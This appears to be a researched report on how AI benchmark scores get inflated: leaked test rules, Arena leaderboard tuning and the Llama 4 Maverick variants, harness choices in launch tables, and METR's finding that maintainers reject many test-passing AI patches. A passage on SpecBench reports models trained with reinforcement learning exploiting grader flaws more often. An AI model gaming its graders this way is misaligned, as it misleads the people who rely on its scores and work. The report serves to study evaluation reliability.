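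Some of these matches could be good guesses. For example, many textbooks give vocal ranges for choral music, and a model made to list its instructions may invent some. The older Kimi K3 is a rough baseline for such guesses because it had much of the same general knowledge and faced the same judge. It matched hidden rules far less often in both settings, and chance would rarely produce a difference as large as nine tasks to one. The newer model probably learned most of what it knows about the hidden rules in the training that separates the two models.

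Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task file to contradict one of the hidden rules, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. This is more revealing than a lower score because extra difficulty can cause many kinds of mistake, but would not usually make a model follow a specific rule that the task contradicts.

It isn't clear how the rules got into the model. The most obvious possibility is that its training included the benchmark's tests. Alternatively, a developer who wanted the model to practise similar tasks might have used a language model to write new ones based on Terminal-Bench. That language model might have read the hidden tests and written their rules into the new instructions. Every task would then look original, and a search for copied questions might find nothing, but this would still be test-item leakage because the content of the hidden tests would have entered training.

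### When a model is unreliable

Models also fail on altered tasks when they have no familiar version to fall back on. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

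The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required them to be right every time, over four attempts at each of the four questions in a group. The models made six attempts at each question, and the researchers used these to estimate the chance that four attempts would all succeed. For a question with c correct answers out of six, the chance is

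C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the correct attempts. The score for a group is the product of the chances for its four questions.

This measure is very strict. Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 attempts at a group of four questions right, for a single-try score of 96%. The chance of four correct attempts is 5/15, or 33%, for the question with one wrong answer and 100% for the other three, so the group's score is 33%.

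The fall from about 97% to 86% comes from applying a stricter scoring rule to the same answers, so it isn't evidence for or against targeting. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and finished collecting them before 16 of the 18 models came out. Those models had no published version of the questions to practise on, and they still failed on some variants. So when a model solves one version of a problem but fails on a close variant, that doesn't show it memorised the first.

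This kind of unreliability does not explain the drops on MaxxBench either. A model that fails one attempt in five at random will do so on both the original and altered tasks. Qin, Liu and colleagues compared average success per attempt on the two sets of tasks, so random failures lower both scores and leave the difference roughly unchanged.

The failures in Humanity's First Exam were unevenly spread. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would be right 16 times in a row only 61% of the time. The actual average was 85.8%, which suggests that the best models handle most groups dependably and have trouble with a few. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

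The questions are also harder than they look, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one model on a test panel got it wrong, and applied a similar rule to the variants. The 86% therefore does not estimate reliability on easy questions in general. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the final originals correctly, even though the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of four raters solved. The raters were not tested on repeated attempts or variants, so there is no human figure comparable to the 86%.

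The table summarises the patterns that different causes should produce, assuming that all the tasks are equally difficult.

| Cause | Original tasks | Altered tasks of the same type | Tasks of another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Some attempts fail | About as many fail | About as many fail |
| Dependence on particular tasks | Few fail | More fail, often with the old solution | More fail |
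| Practice on the task type | Few fail | Few fail | More fail |

Real models probably combine all three. Only the last column can reveal practice on the task type, so the transfer experiments with Django and command-line tasks are more informative about benchmark targeting than lightly edited tasks are.

### What a private test prevents

Test creators can keep a test private from the start instead of changing it after models have become familiar with it. Scale Labs, which publishes rankings of models, says it uses private data to prevent overfitting and open data to make comparisons easier. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private.

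Test questions are hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's servers. Truong and colleagues compare AI benchmarks with the SAT, whose questions the College Board keeps confidential. A student can remember only a little of the exam, but a tester must send the developer every question in full, and the developer may log it. The tester can still withhold the answers and the grading program. In coding tasks, however, the agent also has to read the project's files, so the developer could log much of what it would need to build a similar task.

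A benchmark with matched public and private halves can reveal leakage. If the creators assigned tasks to the halves at random and a model did much better on the public half, difficulty would not explain the difference. Humanity's First Exam suits this test in principle, because its public questions are a balanced sample of the whole. In practice, the best models score so close to 100% on single tries that leakage could hardly raise their scores on the public questions. The stricter measure leaves more room, but with 28 public groups its standard error could exceed six points, so only a large advantage on the public questions would be noticeable.

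Comparisons are much less clear when the private tasks come from a different source. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a test on private code that the company licensed from businesses. The tasks include correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, solving 38.8%. Scores on public coding benchmarks are much higher, but because the tasks differ, it's unclear how much of the gap comes from inflated public scores.

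But private business software could be harder to work on than public projects even for a model that had never seen a benchmark, because companies have their own rules and habits, and one change may affect several services. Real-SWE also has only ten tasks. It scored eight attempts per task for each of eight combinations of model and harness, 640 in all, but repeated attempts don't make up for having so few tasks. With ten tasks, the standard error of a 38.8% score could be as high as 15 points. Current agents often fail at these tasks, but the result doesn't measure how much practice has inflated their other scores.

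### Why secrecy doesn't stop practice

To train for a test, a developer only needs to know what kind of task to expect, and benchmark creators usually announce that. Specific Labs, for instance, names billing, taxes and customer migration on its public page. A training company could invent a thousand business systems with faults in those areas without seeing any of the ten private tasks. The 112 public questions in Humanity's First Exam could also serve as templates for training tasks.

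In experiments by Chen and colleagues, mostly on mathematics problems, such practice was about as effective as having the test. If the same is true of long programming tasks, keeping the questions secret would remove the advantage of copying but leave most of the advantage of practice.

Developers would find it harder to train for a secret test if they also didn't know what kind of skill it rewarded. Truong and colleagues draw on an economic model in which risk-averse workers spread their effort over several tasks because they don't know which of two sets of weights will determine their pay. By analogy, a developer that was unsure whether a test would contain bug fixing, software design or customer service would have to train for all three, which would produce a more broadly useful model.

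However, they recommend keeping only the content of benchmarks private and publishing the design, including what the test is meant to measure and how it is scored. This is reasonable, because users can't interpret a score without knowing what it measures, and a company that runs a completely secret test could favour its customers. But developers can also use a published design to decide what to practise, so a completely secret test would discourage targeting the most, even though its scores would be the hardest to trust.

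Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, explored the effects of secrecy in a simulated market. It contains six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Each developer has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agent skills. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus some random noise:

score ≈ Σ (ability × the benchmark's weight for that ability)

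Customer satisfaction depends on the same abilities as benchmark scores, but weighted by what customers need. On most benchmarks, moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap between the score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matched best, but on a few it widened the gap.

A private test can reflect customer satisfaction less accurately than a public one, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer's model scores 80 for reasoning and 50 for communication, and customers care equally about both. Their satisfaction is 65, and so is the score on a public test with equal weights. If the private version gives three-quarters of the credit to reasoning, the model scores 72.5, which overstates customer satisfaction by 7.5 points. The gap arises because the private test weights the two skills differently from customers, even if nobody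 has cheated or seen the questions in advance.

Developers in the simulation can also learn about a private test. They start with a rough estimate of its weights, which represents what developers could learn from a benchmark's published description, and refine it each time they compare their scores with what they expected. Real developers can do something similar by submitting new models and studying the results. A private test therefore becomes easier to train for when its scores are reported often and in detail.

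The simulation doesn't measure how large these effects are in reality, because its creators chose the abilities, the customers' needs and the way scores work. Dave and colleagues describe it as a source of hypotheses. It does show that secrecy and relevance are separate properties of a test, and that improving one can reduce the other.

A private test can also saturate, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. About four-fifths of Humanity's First Exam was private when it appeared, and five models already scored at least 96% on single tries. Models can reach such scores without any leak, through general improvement, practice on similar tasks, or both. The test's creators could replace it with a new type of task that no developer had prepared for, and the first scores would be unusually informative. Once they published those scores and described the tasks,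 developers could start building training environments for the new type too.

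## Tuned submissions to public leaderboards

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, has compared models by public vote since 2023. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The prompts change every day, so there is no fixed list of questions that could leak. But developers can still tune a model to give the kind of answer visitors prefer, and they can test many versions in private and publish only the best.

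### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that also serves to rate players in games and sports. It gives each model a strength, β, and finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the chance that model i beats model j as

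P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Arena rescales the strengths to look like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead usually means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 20-point lead about 53%. Few users would notice a 20-point difference, but several models on the leaderboard can fall within that range.

### What voters reward

Visitors tend to prefer long answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured this by adding differences in style to the rating formula. For length, they used

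length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length treats answers of 500 and 520 tokens as nearly equal (0.02) and answers of 20 and 40 tokens as very different (0.33). The adjustment also included counts of headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The adjustment may go too far, because answers are sometimes longer for a good reason, such as because they include the working.

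Tone also affects which answers win. In a later analysis, Arena had a language model classify the tone of answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers usually lost to answers in any other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them for fun.

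*From Lists to Emojis* (2025) found that less than 1% of biased data was enough to give a model a significant preference for particular formats.

Developers can also prepare their models for the prompts Arena users are likely to submit. These users are disproportionately programmers and like puzzles. In one released set of 33,000 samples, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. But 7.3% of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, and developers who have one month's prompts have a good idea of what users will ask the next month.

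### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. The launch text, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The experimental version ranked second with that score, but it was not the version that anyone could download.

Arena added the downloadable version a few days later. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a post from 11 April showing it in 32nd place, below months-old models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

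Meta did not deny the difference. The Technology Express quotes a Meta spokesperson describing the leaderboard entry as "a chat-optimized version we experimented with". Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had labelled the entry experimental. Still, in a statement that Willison also reproduces, Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference, and promised to update its rules.

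Arena also published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers. The Decoder (2025) reports that in this data the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. Its rank fell when Arena adjusted for style and tone, so at least part of its success came from presentation.

The released version was still a fairly strong model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines results from many benchmarks, ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of release. That rank is not directly comparable to its Arena rank because the two lists contain different models. But on Arena, the version tuned for voters ranked second and the released version ranked 32nd, which shows how much a developer could gain there by tuning a separate version. A company that chose Maverick for its second-place rank would have received the lower-ranked version.

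In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta after years as its chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was very upset and lost confidence in those involved. The Decoder notes that LeCun was leaving to launch a start-up and was generally scathing about Meta's AI work, which is a reason for some caution. However, the public record supports his account of what happened on Arena. If Meta did the same for other benchmarks, no single Llama 4 model achieved all the scores in the announcement.

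### Testing in private

Maverick's leaderboard entry was one of many versions Meta had tried. Later in April 2025, Singh and colleagues reported that some companies tested large numbers of unreleased models on Arena under code names. To identify these models, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March and asked the models who they were. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them.

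Arena gave developers the results of such tests privately and published a score only if they released the model. A company could therefore test 27 versions and release the one that scored highest. The researchers had no access to Meta's private scores, so they could not show that Meta did this. Many of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this in the paper.

They also tried private testing themselves, submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

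In its published reply, Arena objected that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error, which is correct, since each had a margin of about 20 points. But the criticism still holds, because a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from this kind of error.

Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as it had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. Even under equal rules, though, a large company testing many versions has more chances of a lucky score than a university group testing one.

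### How much the best of N gains

The benefit of luck is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants, and each measured rating differs from the true one by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best measured rating will exceed the true one by

excess = σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. It grows slowly, so going from 27 variants to 50 adds much less than going from one to ten.

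The error depends on the number of votes. If a model meets opponents of about its own strength whose ratings are well established, and there are no ties, the Bradley–Terry formula gives roughly

σ ≈ 347 / √votes

where 347 is 2 × 400 / ln 10. This is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy, and six points after 3,000. The table shows the expected excess in rating points.

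| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. For luck alone to produce these gains, σ would have to be 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. Arena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and their figures do look far too high for identical models.

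A 22-point excess corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against an equally good rival. It could still move a model up about five places, judging by the four models that ranked between the identical copies, whose scores were 17 points apart. Luck of this size probably explains little of the 30-place difference between the two versions of Maverick.

The excess also shrinks once a model is public. If a developer picks a variant whose score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, and Arena then collects 9,000 new votes and weights all 10,000 equally, the score will be only about two points too high. But by then the developer may already have published the higher score in its launch announcement.

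### When the variants really differ

In practice, developers test variants with different post-training, and some of them really are better at winning votes. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings. If these are also normally distributed, the best measured rating will exceed the variants' average by

total gain = m(N) × √(σ² + τ²)

and the share of this gain that is real is

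τ² / (σ² + τ²)

The table applies this to 27 variants with a measurement error of ten points.

| Spread of true ratings (τ) | Total gain | Real gain with voters | Measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

When the variants differ more, the total gain is larger but less of it comes from luck. Fresh votes remove the measurement error and leave the real gain. This supports Arena's argument that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

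However, the real gain is in how Arena's voters rate the model. A variant may have a higher true rating because it reasons better or because its answers are longer and more cheerful, and testing more variants increases the chance of finding either kind. LMArena has defended this kind of tuning, calling it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose users want pleasant conversation, but less reassuring for someone who reads the leaderboard as a measure of reasoning or who wants short, accurate answers.

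### Training on the votes

Developers can use Arena's data for training as well as selection. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it, so companies with more models on the site, or models that appear more often, collect more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data, OpenAI 20.4%, and 83 open-weight models 29.7% combined. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of the battles the researchers sampled, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka.

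Arena disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and put the share at 40.9%. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, since the lower figure counted only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%. Arena also fairly points out that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies make many of those models. Even so, the leading companies get the most material for further tuning.

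To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts collected from the site, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

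| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers report a 112% relative gain in win rate. If human voters had made the same choices as GPT-4o, the improvement would be about 200 rating points under the Bradley–Terry formula, about nine times the 22 points that luck adds with 27 variants.

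Arena objected that the experiment does not show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes. The researchers chose Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a high correlation among ordinary models doesn't guarantee that human voters will rate a model tuned on Arena data as highly as GPT-4o does, so the 200-point estimate applies only to the automatic test.

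The experiment is a clear example of practice on a task type. Training on Arena's prompts greatly improved the model's performance on similar prompts, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed about the same. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains do not extend to broader ability. The MMLU result doesn't establish this, because a model could become much more helpful in conversation without getting better at multiple-choice questions. A test on fresh conversations from another website would have been more informative.

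### Arena's rules since 2025

Arena changed several rules after these disputes. In mid-2025, it promised in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, though not all the prompts and answers. It also started a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models to visitors, although its public code listed only 47 as retired.

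Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records further changes. In July 2025, Arena began to limit how often the most common prompts could count, which removed about 10% of votes and made practice on repeated prompts less useful. In September, it introduced a "preliminary" label for the score of any model that had been tested anonymously. The label stays until the model has collected enough fresh votes after its release. This rule covers more models than Arena's original proposal, which applied the label only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. It is also less specific, since it requires "enough" fresh votes and the proposal required 2,000.

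A case like Maverick's would be harder to repeat. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late 2026, requires a developer that wants a score before the official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, for public models. They could use it to ask for longer or friendlier answers without extra training. The later policy omits the sentence that let developers choose the prompt.

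Developers may still test multiple variants privately and withdraw any they don't want after seeing the results. Arena also continues to share conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many a developer can test at once, for instance to three. If the variants were equally good and each received 1,000 votes, a limit of three would cut the expected excess from 22 points to about nine. Arena has not set a fixed limit, so readers have to rely on the preliminary label and on the range of possible ranks that Arena now shows beside each model's position.

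Arena's leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, uses signals other than votes, such as file downloads and repeated attempts. These signals can reward the wrong behaviour even when nobody has tuned for them. According to Arena, its original "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that was right from the start earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September.

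Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models using programs trained to predict its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. Automatic judges cost less than human votes, but they could also make tuning easier, because a developer could train a similar judge on Arena's published data and use it thousands of times before submitting a model.

### Harnesses in launch tables

A developer can raise a coding agent's score by choosing a better harness, without changing the model. Arena names the harness in some of its coding entries, such as "gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh (codex-harness)", but companies' launch tables are often less clear about which harness was used.

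An early dispute concerned OpenAI's o1 model. Reiter (2025) reports that the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thought OpenAI's set-up could perhaps be justified but made comparison with other entries meaningless. A company can defend its set-up by saying that customers will also use the model with good tools, but this defence works only if the competing models in the table had equally good tools.

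Four launches in the first days of September 2026 raised the same question. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the scores that the companies reported for their new models on DeepSWE, the set of 113 long programming tasks:

| Model | Developer | Reported DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
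| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

Meta's coding agent ranks first in these numbers and Anthropic's is well behind, though each company tested its own model under its own conditions, which it disclosed only in part. Meta and Google both took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard. Marie doesn't object to reusing published scores if the source is clear and the test conditions are the same. But a company may search for the best settings for its new model and then compare the result with an older or less carefully prepared run of a competitor's model.

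The same model can also have very different scores in different companies' tables, as these examples from Marie show.

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Some of Meta's figures are better for its rivals. On AutomationBench they are about twice as high as Anthropic's, so the table doesn't show a simple attempt to make competitors look bad. More likely, the companies used different benchmark versions, tools or limits on time and computing power. A reader who took Opus 5's score from one table and a new model's score from the other could see a large gain or loss that had nothing to do with either model.

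Muse Spark's 1.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE equals about one and a half tasks, too few to show which model is better even under identical conditions. The eight-point gap between Muse Spark and Fable is more substantial, but a change of harness could produce a gap that large. Marie cites earlier work with SWE-agent that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points.

Running all four models in one harness would remove the differences in set-up, but the experiment by Ivison and colleagues suggests that this could disadvantage a model trained in a different one. A launch table would be much easier to interpret if it gave two scores for every model, one in a shared harness and one in the harness its developer recommends.

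## Why code that passes the tests may still be rejected

Even if every company tested its coding agent in the same harness, the scores would still depend on what the grader checks. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch (a set of edits to a project's code) succeeds if it passes the hidden unit tests. In a real open-source project, it would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the programmers who decide which contributions to merge. METR had maintainers review AI-written patches that had passed the tests, and the maintainers rejected many of them.

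### What the tests leave out

SWE-bench uses tests from the programmers who fixed the original bugs, and these tests cover only part of the behaviour that matters. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task in which a complete fix affects both how the software escapes special characters and how it processes web addresses. The tests check only the escaping, so a patch that gets that right will pass even if the rest is missing.

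Other faults don't change a program's behaviour, at least at first. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists duplicated logic, unnecessary complexity and fragile assumptions among the problems a passing patch may contain. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) therefore point out in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* that "resolved", the usual term for a success, means only that the benchmark accepted the patch.

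Suppose a share p of a model's patches pass the tests, and maintainers would merge a share m of those. If they would reject everything that fails the tests, the benchmark score exceeds the merge rate by

gap = p − p × m = p × (1 − m)

With p at 60% and m at 70%, the gap is 18 points.

Training against such tests may widen the gap. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, a tidy patch and a clumsy one that both pass are rewarded equally. Clumsy patches may be easier to find, and training would then reinforce them more often, lowering m. METR's *Research Update* (2025) similarly infers that models trained with automatic graders will probably do better on work that such graders can score. But m could also rise, because a model that understands a project better may write better code in every respect.

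Some indirect evidence supports the inference. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in their graders from 0.6% to 13.9%. However, exploiting a grader is different from writing a genuine but untidy patch, and maintainers' reviews are better evidence about such patches.

### How maintainers judged 296 patches

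In METR's main study, published in March 2026, four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models that Epoch AI had already run on the benchmark: GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' pass rates on these 95 issues were close to their rates on all 500.

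The counts for each model add up to 265 patches that passed the tests. METR apparently used the other 31, which had failed, to check its assumption that maintainers would reject any failing patch. These 31 covered 27 issues, and METR found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

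This blinding matters because reviewers hold AI-written code to a different standard. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 64.9% said they had less initial trust in AI-written contributions. If doubt remained after review, 19.4% would block a human's contribution and 43.9% would block an AI's. Rejections in everyday work are also hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers who marked a contribution as low-quality AI work usually gave no reason, and the reasons they did give included "looks AI to me". METR's blinding was imperfect, though, because AI-written code has patterns that an experienced reviewer may recognise.

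The reviews differed from normal practice in two other ways. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any. This favoured the models, since a project would normally require tests.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

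Maintainers can reject good code too. To measure how often, METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. They rated these human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of the rejections were probably about details on which reviewers differ. METR then adjusted the models' results:

adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68

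METR reports an average gap between test scores and merge rates of 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Together, these two figures imply the following averages for the five models:

| Out of 100 tasks | Number |
|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests | 58 |
| Patches that maintainers accept | 23 |
| Accepted patches after adjustment (23 / 0.68) | 34 |
| Remaining gap (58 − 34) | 24 |

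Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject about four in ten of the patches that pass the tests. METR's own summary gives the share as roughly half.

Dividing by 0.68 is correct if maintainers mistakenly reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the true share of mergeable patches is lower than 34%. The adjusted gap could instead be too wide, because maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches as part of their own project and accepted them for that reason, which would make the baseline too high.

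The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on only 47 patches. Its standard error is about seven points, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at the lower end of this range and 30 at the upper end. METR's standard error of 2.7 points for the gap doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap remains substantial across the whole range.

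The choice of grader has an even larger effect on a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the tests determined success, and about eight minutes when the maintainers did. These estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length.

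### Why the slower trend is weak evidence

Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. METR calls this only weak evidence that real progress is slower, because the result depends on which models and projects the analysis includes. In the table, standard errors are in brackets, and a negative number in the last column means merge rates rose faster than test scores.

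| Results included | Average gap (points) | How much more slowly merge rates rose (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but the difference in trend nearly disappears among the leading models and reverses for scikit-learn. With only five models, one outlier can change the slope considerably.

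Merge rates would have risen more slowly than test scores even if the quality of passing patches had stayed the same. The oldest model passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues, and the newest, released about 15 months later, passed on 63, a rise of about 28 percentage points a year. The adjusted merge rate averaged 58% of the test score. If it had stayed at that ratio throughout, it would have risen by about 16 points a year, 12 points more slowly than the test score. The observed difference was slightly smaller, at 9.6 points a year. The study therefore provides no evidence that passing patches became less acceptable to maintainers as developers trained more against automatic graders.

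Reading the benchmark's points as usable patches still exaggerates progress. When 28 more patches in every hundred pass the tests, maintainers would merge only about 16 more.

### What the maintainers objected to

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the fault or broke other code, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests missed the errors in the first group, a problem earlier researchers had also found. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one analysis in which 12.75% of an early agent's patches were wrong but passed, and another in which 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong. If these rates still held, most of METR's gap would have to come from code quality, but both analyses used older systems than most of METR's.

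Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's merge rate rose little, though many more of its failures involved only code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Opus 4 on 60, yet maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Models with similar test scores can therefore leave maintainers with quite different amounts of work.

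METR says its results do not establish a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. If a maintainer asked for an existing helper function to be used, an agent might well produce an acceptable patch a few minutes later. METR also thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems with style and project standards.

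### The smaller study from 2025

METR's August 2025 study found an even larger gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the original programmers' tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 from two projects | 95 from three projects |
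| Models | 1 | 5 |
| Reviewers | METR's staff | The projects' maintainers |
| Human patches for comparison | None reviewed blind | 47 |
| Average size of the human solution | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Passing patches reviewed | 4 | 265 |
| Passing patches judged mergeable | None | About 58% after adjustment |

Only four patches passed, and even if half of all passing patches were mergeable, all four would still be unmergeable about one time in 16. The tasks were also much larger, so more could go wrong. The 2025 reviewers counted missing tests as a fault in all four passing patches, but this doesn't explain the result, because every patch had at least two other faults.

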